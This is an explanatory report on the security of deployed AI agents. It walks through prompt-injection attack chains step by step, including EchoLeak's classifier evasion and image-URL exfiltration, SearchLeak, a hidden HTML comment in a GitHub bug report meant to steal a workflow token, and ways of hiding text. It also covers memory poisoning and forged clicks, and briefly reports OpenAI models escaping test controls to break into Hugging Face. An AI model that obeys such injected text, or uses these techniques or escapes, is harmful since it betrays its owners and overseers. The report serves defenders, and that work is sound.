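# The security of deployed AI agents: prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and whether protection keeps pace with adoption

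## What a deployed AI agent is and who might attack it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which the software around it runs. A chatbot can explain how to dispute an invoice, while an agent can find the invoice in a mailbox, compare it with the order and write to the supplier. Agent security is the part of computer security that studies how outsiders take control of agents and what their owners can do about it. The two main kinds of attack are prompt injection, in which an outsider writes text that an agent follows as if its owner had written it, and supply-chain attacks, in which an outsider tampers with the components from which people build agents.

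The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses outside tools to carry out tasks for a user. Because an agent has tools, deceiving it can lead it to send an email or alter a file, whereas a deceived chatbot would only give a bad answer. An agent also works with the user's access rights, since it acts on the user's behalf.

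### One task, step by step

One example of a deployed AI agent is an office assistant that reads its owner's mailbox, searches the company's files and sends replies. Its owner, a sales manager at a pump manufacturer, might ask it to answer the customers who wrote overnight about their deliveries.

1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. At this point it holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the manager's request.
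2. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mail-reading tool and asks for messages since the previous evening.
3. The software runs that call on the mail server through the manager's account. It adds the result, five messages, to the context.
4. The software sends the longer context back to the model. One customer wants to know when order 4471 will ship, so the model requests a file search for that number. The search returns the delivery schedule and also, because it mentions the same order, a confidential sheet of customer discounts.
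5. The model requests a call to the sending tool, with the customer's address and the text of a reply. Many products pause here and show the owner a preview. Once she approves, the software sends the message.
6. After the last reply the model writes a short summary with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers using the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model only writes requests, and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, takes every action. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its GPT models, describes the same cycle. After running a tool, the application sends the model the tool descriptions, the original request, the model's call and the tool's output, and the model then answers or requests another call.

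So the context grows, and it mixes text from very different sources. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, sorts an agent's inputs by how far they should be trusted. It counts the developer's and the user's instructions as trusted, the results of tool calls as untrusted, and documents from a reference database and the model's training data as somewhere in between. An ordinary program would take these inputs through separate channels, but an agent keeps them all in one context, separated only by textual markers. By step 5 the assistant's context holds the manager's instruction, mail from people she may never have met and her firm's discounts, and the model bases its next tool call on all three.

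### Tools, connectors, skills, memory and credentials

A tool is a function with a name, a description and a list of arguments; a mail-sending tool might take an address and a body. The model receives only the description and whatever the function returns, not the code. According to OpenAI's guide, the descriptions go into the system message, so whoever writes a tool's description writes part of the model's context.

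The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers those tools and data to agents. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?*, developers previously had to write separate code to connect to Google Drive, Slack and every other service. The standard has spread widely. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits, though one developer's automated systems can download the same kit many times.

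A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a task. The sales manager might install one that sets out how her firm words a delivery notice. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the name and description of every installed skill enter the context at startup, and the full instructions follow when the model selects the skill as relevant to a task. The article also warns that a malicious skill can direct the model to send private data elsewhere.

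Memory is text that an agent stores and brings back into later contexts, such as the owner's preferences or the state of an unfinished job. It differs a good deal between products. Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork is a commercial office assistant much like the one in the example, and its memory does not outlast a single conversation, according to Microsoft's *Application card* for the product. The Frontier Model Forum points out that where memory does persist, an agent can keep acting on a false entry long after the original source is gone.

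Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to other systems that a request comes from someone with permission. The harness can attach them to a tool call without showing them to the model. Credentials determine what an agent can access, and they usually give it the same access as its user. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* states that "Cowork inherits your permissions," so the assistant can open any file or email that its user can. For most employees, that is far more than any one task needs.

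### The main kinds of deployed agent

Four kinds come up again and again in security work. They differ in whose text they read and in what they can do afterwards.

| Kind of agent | What it reads | What it can do | Whose access it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Email, calendars, chat, company files | Send mail, post messages, schedule meetings, create and edit documents | The employee's office account |
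| Coding agent | Source code, documentation, bug reports, software packages by other people | Edit files, run commands, install software | The developer's computer and the keys stored on it |
| Browser agent | Any web page it visits | Click, type, fill in forms, start purchases | The sites where the user has logged in |
| Agent in an automated build system | Bug reports, comments, proposed code changes | Run tests, label reports, change code, sometimes publish it | Keys that belong to the software project |

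Real products fit more than one of these rows. Copilot Cowork mainly handles mail and documents, but for some tasks it also operates websites by clicking, scrolling and typing. It can also run on a schedule, and for recurring jobs it may collect the owner's approvals in advance so that nobody has to be present when it works.

Coding agents have the most open-ended tool, the command line, which lets them do nearly anything the developer's account allows. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison advised developers to run unattended coding agents in an isolated environment and to keep home directories, cloud credentials and SSH keys (files that unlock remote machines) away from them. An agent run without isolation can probably reach all of these.

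An agent in a build system (the tools that test and package software whenever someone changes it) often runs without a person operating it. An event, such as a new bug report, starts it. Public software projects usually let anyone file a bug report, so a stranger can choose when the agent runs and supply some of the text it reads.

### Three dangers that people confuse

Discussions of agents and security often confuse three dangers, which differ in whose wishes the harmful action serves. In the first, owners use their own agents to attack others, for example by having them search a company's network for weaknesses. In the second, the harm serves nobody's wishes, because the agent misread its task or pursued it by means that its owner would have forbidden. In the third, an outsider hijacks someone else's agent and uses it for the outsider's own ends.

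AI agents can cause serious harm even without an attacker. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The remedies also differ. A model provider can close the account of a criminal who uses an agent to attack others, but that doesn't help a sales manager whose own assistant has just obeyed a stranger. Definitions of agent security vary. The Frontier Model Forum includes both accidents and hijackings but excludes people who use agents to attack. From here on, this report uses the term only for the hijacking of someone else's agent. Some protections also help against accidents, since a limit on what an agent can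 delete applies whatever the cause.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Norm Hardy, gave this kind of weakness its name. It tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

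Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He could not fault any single line of the code. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks that authority.

The office assistant fits the description closely. A customer who writes to the sales manager cannot open the discount sheet or send mail from the manager's address, but the assistant can do both. Suppose the customer's email contains a sentence that the model follows as an instruction, and the assistant looks up the sheet and mails it out. Every permission check succeeds. The file server confirms that the manager may read the sheet, and the mail server confirms that she may send messages, but neither has any information about where the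 instruction came from.

An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics in one part of the code and its debugging output in another, so a programmer could tie each part to its own authority. Hardy favoured capabilities, tokens that identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and since users cannot hand over a capability they do not hold, the billing records would have been safe. A language model has no such separate parts; it processes the manager's instruction and the customer's email in the same computation, and the resulting tool call does not reliably show which of them led to it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable"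 and argues that designers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it. This argument is about the model. The harness is ordinary code, so a programmer can still make it refuse a call.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Researchers and companies test agents against an attacker with modest powers. This attacker mainly writes text that the agent may read, such as an email to the owner, a public web page, a bug report or a comment in a shared document. The attacker can also publish components that the owner may install, such as an MCP server, a skill or a software package. Neither requires a break-in. The attacker may also work at the company, since a colleague who can edit a shared file but cannot open the payroll is in much the same position as the customer.

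An attacker does not need to know the model's inner workings. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 28 assume an attacker who can observe only what the system does, and 9 assume access to the model's internals. If a product is sold to the public, an attacker can also buy a subscription and test an attack on a private copy before sending it to the real target.

The attacker cannot log in as the owner, type into the owner's conversation with the agent, rewrite the developer's instructions or call the tools directly. An attacker who had the manager's password would not need to go through her assistant. The attacker also does not know what else is in the mailbox, when the agent will next run or whether the owner will look closely at an approval request.

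These limits apply to how an attack begins and have little bearing on how much damage it can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which a successful injection gives the attacker the agent's tools. In the sales manager's case, a stranger could search every file she can open and send mail in her name. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* warns users that the product may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and makes them responsible for whatever it does on their behalf.

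## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its owner. For example, a customer might plant a sentence in an email that gets a sales manager's AI assistant to send out the discount sheet. If the assistant ignores the sentence, the attempt fails.

The email contains no malicious code. It is an attack only because the request, which would be ordinary from the manager, came from someone else.

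### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the agent picks it up while working, from an email, a web page or a bug report. In a direct attack the user works against the developer. On 15 September 2022, for example, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon wrote posts that made it publish its instructions. In an indirect attack the user is usually the victim. Office assistants and coding agents mostly face indirect attacks, since outsiders cannot type into their owners' conversations. Wang and colleagues found that most research on agents now concentrates on indirect attacks.

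Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to make a model break the rules its maker trained into it, such as a rule against explaining how to build a weapon. It doesn't require a third party. In March 2024 Willison complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. The difference matters because an injected instruction need not ask for anything a model would normally refuse. Sending a file to a customer is part of the assistant's job, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop an injection that asks for this. An attacker can also use jailbreaking techniques inside injected text.

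According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of attacks, from the security non-profit OWASP and the research organisation MITRE, instead class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This has some logic, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. But buyers then have to find out which of the two a product offering "prompt injection protection" covers.

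### How the idea developed

In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI under the name "command injection". It became more widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to his request that the text might contain such tricks.

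A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name now in common use, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though a Twitter user had used the same phrase in May. Willison argued that the trick was a security problem because companies were already building products on GPT-3 by appending their customers' text to a fixed prompt.

The first studies soon followed. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) summarises work by Perez and Ribeiro (2022), who attacked another early OpenAI model and distinguished two aims. Goal hijacking makes the model print a phrase chosen by the attacker instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's instructions. In both, the attacker entered text through the application's own input field. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection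 in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that once an application fetches outside text and calls other programs, an attacker can reach its users remotely, and they demonstrated this on applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a weakness in websites that has been around for nearly thirty years. Programs use SQL to query databases. A careless programmer builds a query by pasting what a visitor typed, such as a user name, into a command. The visitor can then type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and add a command for the database to run, such as one that deletes a whole table.

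Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill it, so the database never interprets that text as a command. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that better defaults and approaches have since made it rare on websites.

Willison at first hoped for an equivalent in language models, with separate inputs for instructions and data. One of OpenAI's models already accepted the two separately, but text in the data input could still hijack it. Goodside tried wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks, in a format programmers use for data, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that too. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how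 to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought an equivalent of the parameterised query would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the design of language models at the time.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A database runs commands and stores values through separate procedures, but in a language model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". He regards the usual remedies, such as marking the data or training models to prioritize instructions, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

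Current models do have those remedies. The harness labels each stretch of the context as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and an attacker cannot change the labels. AI companies train their models to obey the user and to treat tool output as information. Willison nevertheless said in June 2025 that models cannot consider where tokens came from once they process them.

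Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels have the intended effect inside a model. They put each label in turn on the same passages of ordinary web text and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and labelled them as tool output. The models still represented these messages much as they represented user text. On average, the classifier put the probability of user text at 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and the probability of tool output at no more than 20 per cent.

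Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file. The attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the injected request looked least like user text to the classifier, and 70 per cent of the time when it looked most like it. They conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones. However, they tested four openly available models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may distinguish the roles better.

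### A bug report to Google's gemini-cli project

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line program for using its Gemini models. Its developers work in public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and anyone with an account can file a bug report. A Google agent checks new reports for duplicates. On 29 July 2026 somebody filed report 28575, which Nakibly and Babo later found in their survey of hidden text on GitHub, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026).

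A maintainer who opened the report on GitHub saw a routine complaint that the program crashed on startup when the user's key contained special characters. The agent received the report's raw text, which also included an HTML comment that GitHub does not display.

The attacker had disguised the comment as a system maintenance notice that nobody should remove. It addressed the reader as Gemini CLI's duplicate-finding agent, operating in a "maintenance verification mode" that the attacker had invented. In that mode, the agent's only task was to run a command that supposedly verified the system's integrity. The command would instead have copied the automated workflow's access token, the credential with which the workflow acts on GitHub, to a place where later steps could read it. It would also have re-encoded the token so that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs no longer recognised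 it, and stored it under a name that resembled the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed or posted that output would have published the token.

The notice would have looked absurd to a person who knew the project, because nobody sends maintenance orders inside a stranger's bug report, but its wording was more plausible to a model. A developer's standing instructions typically tell an agent what it is and what its task is, and the comment did the same in the same tone. It also named the agent's real tool for running commands. Nakibly and Babo point out that such names appear only in a project's workflow definitions, so the attacker must have read those first, which anyone can do in a public project. If Ye and colleagues are right about the cause, this resemblance to the developer's text could outweigh a label identifying the report as outside material.

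Nakibly and Babo do not report that Google's agent obeyed the attacker. When they replayed the report offline to five recent models acting as triage agents, with simplified instructions and imitation tools, none carried out the theft. The comment was still in place on 10 November, more than three months after the attacker posted it.

### Ways of hiding the text

Attackers hide text from people but leave it readable to the agent. This works when the software passes the agent the underlying text of a page or message, while a person sees only the displayed version.

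HTML comments are the simplest way to hide text aimed at AI systems and, on GitHub at least, by far the most common. Nakibly and Babo searched the description files of two million popular projects and found such text, most of it harmless, in 107. In 105 of those, it was in an HTML comment. Comments need no special characters, and developers already use them for legitimate notes, so one more does not stand out.

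Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes characters that are invisible on screen. One block, the tag characters, parallels the basic Latin alphabet, so an author can use it to spell out an invisible message. Zero-width characters can also encode a message. Security demonstrations often use these techniques, but Nakibly and Babo found only one description file that used them to instruct an agent. Its author wanted language models to praise every contribution by a certain person and to keep the instruction confidential.

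A third way to hide text is to match its colour to the background. Willison reported that Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor used white text on a white web page to attack Writer.com, a writing assistant that could summarise web pages. Styling can also shrink text to nothing or stop it from displaying. GitHub strips most such styling, but other sites that show the same file may apply it.

Some attackers also encode their hidden instructions to get past automatic filters. In one project's description file, a comment contained a string of hexadecimal digits that decoded to an instruction to buy the project's cryptocurrency tokens. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases misses such a string, but a model can often decode it.

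An agent may open a message before its owner does, so an attacker does not always need to hide the instructions in it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the company planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

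### Hard cases

David C gives the example of a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the screening software to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. This is plainly prompt injection. If the hidden text only praises the applicant and lists skills she doesn't have, it falls outside the definition, because it contains no instruction and the model still does the task the recruiter set, though with false information. Such deception also works on people. The distinction is less clear when false information comes with an order. In a bug report to a Microsoft project, an attacker claimed that the report had already passed review and told the triage agent that it therefore had to let the report through.

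Keep-out notices are hard to classify because, like attacks, they are text that an outsider writes to change what somebody else's agent does. A website may tell AI crawlers to stay away, and some software projects hide notes telling AI agents not to fill in the part of a form reserved for people. Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack when its purpose is to turn an agent against the person or project it works for, so they class keep-out notices as defensive. By the same test, a project that tells its own triage agent to skip a report is configuring it, while a stranger who writes the same words may be attacking it. The test works well for counting attacks but reveals little about how vulnerable an agent is. An agent that obeys a keep-out notice because it treats every command it reads as its owner's will also obey a malicious command.

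The colleague's email is the hardest case. Before a trip, the sales manager tells her assistant to handle whatever her team needs. A colleague then emails asking the assistant to send the new delivery schedule to the warehouse. The assistant should do so, because the manager has delegated such requests. It should refuse if a customer asks for the discount sheet in the same tone, or if the colleague asks for a copy of the manager's employment contract. The right response depends on what the manager meant to delegate, which she may never have spelled out. Neither the wording of an email nor the sender's name is enough to decide. Ignoring every emailed request would protect the assistant well against injection but make it useless for this job. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent, because the agent has permission to let what it reads determine what it does, and they found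 that many defences and tests overlook them.

### Whether a general cure exists

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. The admission carries some weight because the company was promoting a browser agent in the same post. Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), stating that prevention is impossible "in the general case". David C is more careful and says there may never be a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

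None of them offers a proof. Schneier makes his claim in one line with a link to a paper. A reader commented that the paper concerns jailbreaking, and suggested that a differently designed model might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. That objection seems fair, since the evidence about role labels comes from models of the current design. Better separation would stop the stranger who poses as the developer. But even a model that could identify the author of every sentence would still have to work out which requests in the colleague's email the owner wants it to honour.

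Companies still use email even though fraudulent messages fool people, and owners of AI agents may not need a complete fix for prompt injection if failures become rare enough. Schneier himself says defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. He cites a benchmark on which attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk by finding new attacks before criminals do.

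Willison (2025) writes in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Unlike the rate of accidents, a defence's failure rate can rise, because attackers look for wording that works and reuse it. Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. In the results Schneier cites, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. If that rate held outside the benchmark, an email sent to 10,000 assistants would hijack about twenty of them.

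Whether twenty hijackings are tolerable depends on what each assistant can do. If an assistant can only sort mail into folders, the attacker can do little more than misfile messages, but even one hijacking could be serious if the assistant has the sales manager's full access. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

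## How an injected instruction leads to harm

Since the damage from a hijacking depends on the agent's tools and access, some combinations of the two are more dangerous than others.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows it can read the private data and send it to the attacker.

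Security researchers call that delivery exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read. An agent can do this with a tool that sends email, but Willison points out that almost any web request will do. The agent can add private data to the end of a web address, and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. An agent therefore has a channel if it can fetch a web page, show an image that the user's browser loads or offer a link that the user might click. A page-fetching tool can send out anything that fits in an address, even if its owner thinks of it as read-only.

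A single component can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could open private code, publish proposed changes and read bug reports, which anyone can file. An attacker could file a report telling the agent to copy private material into a public proposal.

Willison listed 17 products and features in which he or others had seen this kind of theft demonstrated since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. The model was still just as easy to fool, but it could no longer send out what it had collected. No vendor can do this for owners who combine tools from different sources, because one company's tool may hold the private data while another's provides the channel.

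### Removing one element from the office assistant

The sales manager's assistant has all three capabilities, and each of them is hard to remove.

To remove the assistant's access to private data, she could give it a separate mailbox for delivery questions and a schedule that any customer may see. The assistant could then no longer read the discount sheet. But the new mailbox would still collect customers' messages, and one customer could try to get another's messages.

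Without untrusted content, the assistant could read only what she and her colleagues have written, so it could no longer do its job of answering customers. Even then, some untrusted text could reach it, because a colleague may have pasted a customer's remark into the delivery schedule, including any instruction it contained.

The third option gives up the least, because the assistant could still draft replies for the manager to send, which saves her most of the work. But removing the sending tool is not enough if the assistant can still look things up on the web or display external images. The manager might also send a draft without noticing that it quotes somebody else's discount.

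### Harm without exfiltration

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can also do serious harm without access to confidential data and without sending any data out. If an assistant can delete files, an attacker only needs to get it to read a malicious instruction. If it can pay invoices, the attacker can send a false invoice with an instruction to approve it.

The news aggregator Particle News reported that the security company Forcepoint had found ten prompt injections on live websites in April 2026. One was written to make agents erase files and another to trigger a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Their presence on the web does not show that any agent complied.

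An owner who has broken up the trifecta therefore still has to check what the agent can change or spend. Requiring the sales manager's approval for outgoing mail would protect the discount sheet, but an injected instruction could still damage the delivery schedule if the assistant can overwrite it without her approval.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a way for an outsider to extract data from it with one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral's case study of the attack, *EchoLeak* (2025), notes that Copilot could not send email on its own. It therefore seemed to lack the third element of the trifecta, and much of the researchers' work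 went into finding a substitute.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gave Aim Labs' own account of the chain.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI.
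2. The email waits in the mailbox. Copilot looks up passages related to each question and adds them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Since an attacker cannot know what the employee will ask, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office subjects, such as taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with genuine company material.
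4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. A security rule on the page allowed images only from approved domains, and the attacker's was not among them. The researchers therefore directed the request to a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received.
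6. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the stolen information in it.

The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved. The context held only some of what the employee could open, but the attacker could repeat the theft whenever Copilot retrieved the email again.

The model follows the attacker only in step 4. In the other steps, ordinary software lets the instructions in or the data out, so Microsoft could block the attack without making the model harder to fool. It deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft changed Copilot to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They add that the company reportedly gave customers options to limit Copilot's use of external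 messages.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but researchers were the only people known to have used it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

A year later the security company Varonis got data out of the same product by a similar route. In its *SearchLeak* (2026) attack, the victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site, and the link contains an instruction that Copilot runs as a search. Copilot finds an email and puts its title into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. This time the request went through Bing, Microsoft's search engine,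 as the approved go-between. An email's title can be enough to break into an account, since many services put login codes there. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, but the second leak suggests that a large product can contain many outgoing channels.

### Why EchoLeak counts as zero-click

A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim beyond using the agent as usual. The EchoLeak victim doesn't open the attacker's email, follow a link or approve anything. SearchLeak is a one-click attack because nothing happens until the victim follows a link.

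EchoLeak is not quite "zero-click", since the employee has to ask Copilot a question. Ravia argues that the attack does not rely on any specific behaviour, and the email covered enough subjects that many ordinary questions would trigger it. The label matters because companies train their staff to distrust strange links and attachments. That training might stop SearchLeak, but it gives an employee no way to avoid EchoLeak except not using Copilot. An agent that runs on a schedule, or whenever somebody files a bug report, can be attacked without an employee asking it anything.

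### Harm that outlasts the session

An attack like EchoLeak works only while the attacker's text is in the context. Attackers can get around that limit by having the agent save something it will read again.

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an agent's stored memory. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post for Forcepoint, Faizan gives the example of a company's travel assistant that reads a web page about flight disruption. Hidden text on the page names the attacker's firm as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that firm. By then, its context may contain nothing that looks like an attack, only a remembered fact about travel.

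The post illustrates how the attack could work but does not measure the risk. Faizan labels the example a concept, and the accompanying program imitates an agent using fixed text patterns instead of a language model. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported that the attack had already worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Faizan's post contains no tests of those products.

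Promptfoo's *Hidden in Memory* (2026) summarises a paper in which researchers tried to plant invented memories through outside documents, using real models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured separately whether the system stored the memory, whether it retrieved the memory in a later session and whether the memory then changed what the assistant did. An attack has to succeed at all three stages to do harm, so if each stage worked half the time, only one attempt in eight would be harmful. The documents and sessions were synthetic.

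MINJA is an older attack whose developers reported planting memories in more than 95 per cent of attempts and achieving the attack's aim in more than 70 per cent, according to Red Sky Alliance's *MINJA*. The developers used small models that are now well out of date, and a January 2026 paper on agents for health records objected that the conditions were idealised.

Companies have nevertheless attempted memory poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) described how some put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and does not show how many assistants stored the claim or acted on it.

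An attack on a coding agent can also persist in a configuration file. Many of these agents load a file of standing instructions from the project folder whenever they start. If a web page hijacks an agent and gets it to add a line to that file, the next session loads the line alongside the developer's own instructions, and the model is likely to follow it. Clearing the conversation doesn't remove the line, though anyone who checks the file can easily delete it. If the developer shares the project before then, colleagues' agents load the line too.

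### From one agent to another

Attackers can write an injected instruction so that it spreads from one agent to another. A hijacked office assistant might copy the attacker's text into its replies, where the recipients' assistants read it and do the same. Greshake and colleagues, who described indirect prompt injection in 2023, demonstrated this in the laboratory with an email assistant they had built, not with a deployed product.

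Such a message keeps spreading only if each hijacking causes more than one new hijacking on average. Suppose each hijacked assistant writes to 20 people who use similar assistants. If 2 per cent of those assistants obey, each hijacking leads to an average of 0.4 new ones and the outbreak dies away. If 10 per cent obey, each leads to two and the outbreak grows. A modest improvement in resistance could therefore stop an outbreak without protecting every individual. An outbreak is also more likely to grow in an office where everyone uses the same assistant, because wording that works on one probably works on the rest.

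Agents that cooperate on a task give an injected instruction a shorter path to harm. If one agent reads web pages and passes its notes to a second that can send email, the attacker's text may reach the second agent as a report from the first. Dividing the trifecta between two agents gives little protection if the second trusts whatever the first writes.

### When the software fails and the model is not fooled

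Some attackers take control of an agent without deceiving the model. Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension (an add-on program) that lets Anthropic's Claude read and operate web pages for the user. In spring 2026 the security company LayerX found that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could send it commands. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside requests to nine fixed tasks, whose wording is stored in Claude for Chrome. Three of these tasks have Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

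In July The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that another firm, Manifold Security, had found a way to start those tasks without the user. A task begins when someone clicks a certain button on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check. A second extension with permission to run code on claude.ai could therefore create the button, choose a task and forge the click. Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of code.

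By default, an approval box appeared, and Claude read nothing until the user agreed. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran at once. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 under "Act without asking".

The attack is not a good example of indirect prompt injection, although Manifold classed it as one. Anthropic wrote the prompt that the model follows, and the prompt arrives the way a user's request normally does. The attacker fakes only the click, and the model has no information about the click. Manifold got the same result with all three Claude models it tried, and better training would not have changed that.

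An ordinary software fix is possible because the extension can check whether a click came from a script, which the model cannot. Manifold proposed one line of code that rejects any click the browser has marked as coming from a script. This check gives the same result every time, whereas a model resists injected text only with some probability. When the extension left beta in August, GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) highlighted its defences against prompt injection. A defence that looks for malicious text would not detect a forged click on one of Anthropic's own tasks, because no malicious text is involved.

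The flaw is easy to fix, but it was still unpatched as of 14 July, nearly eight weeks after Manifold reported it on 21 May. Anthropic closed Manifold's report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report from LayerX. The Hacker News unpacked the 7 July version and found the check still missing.

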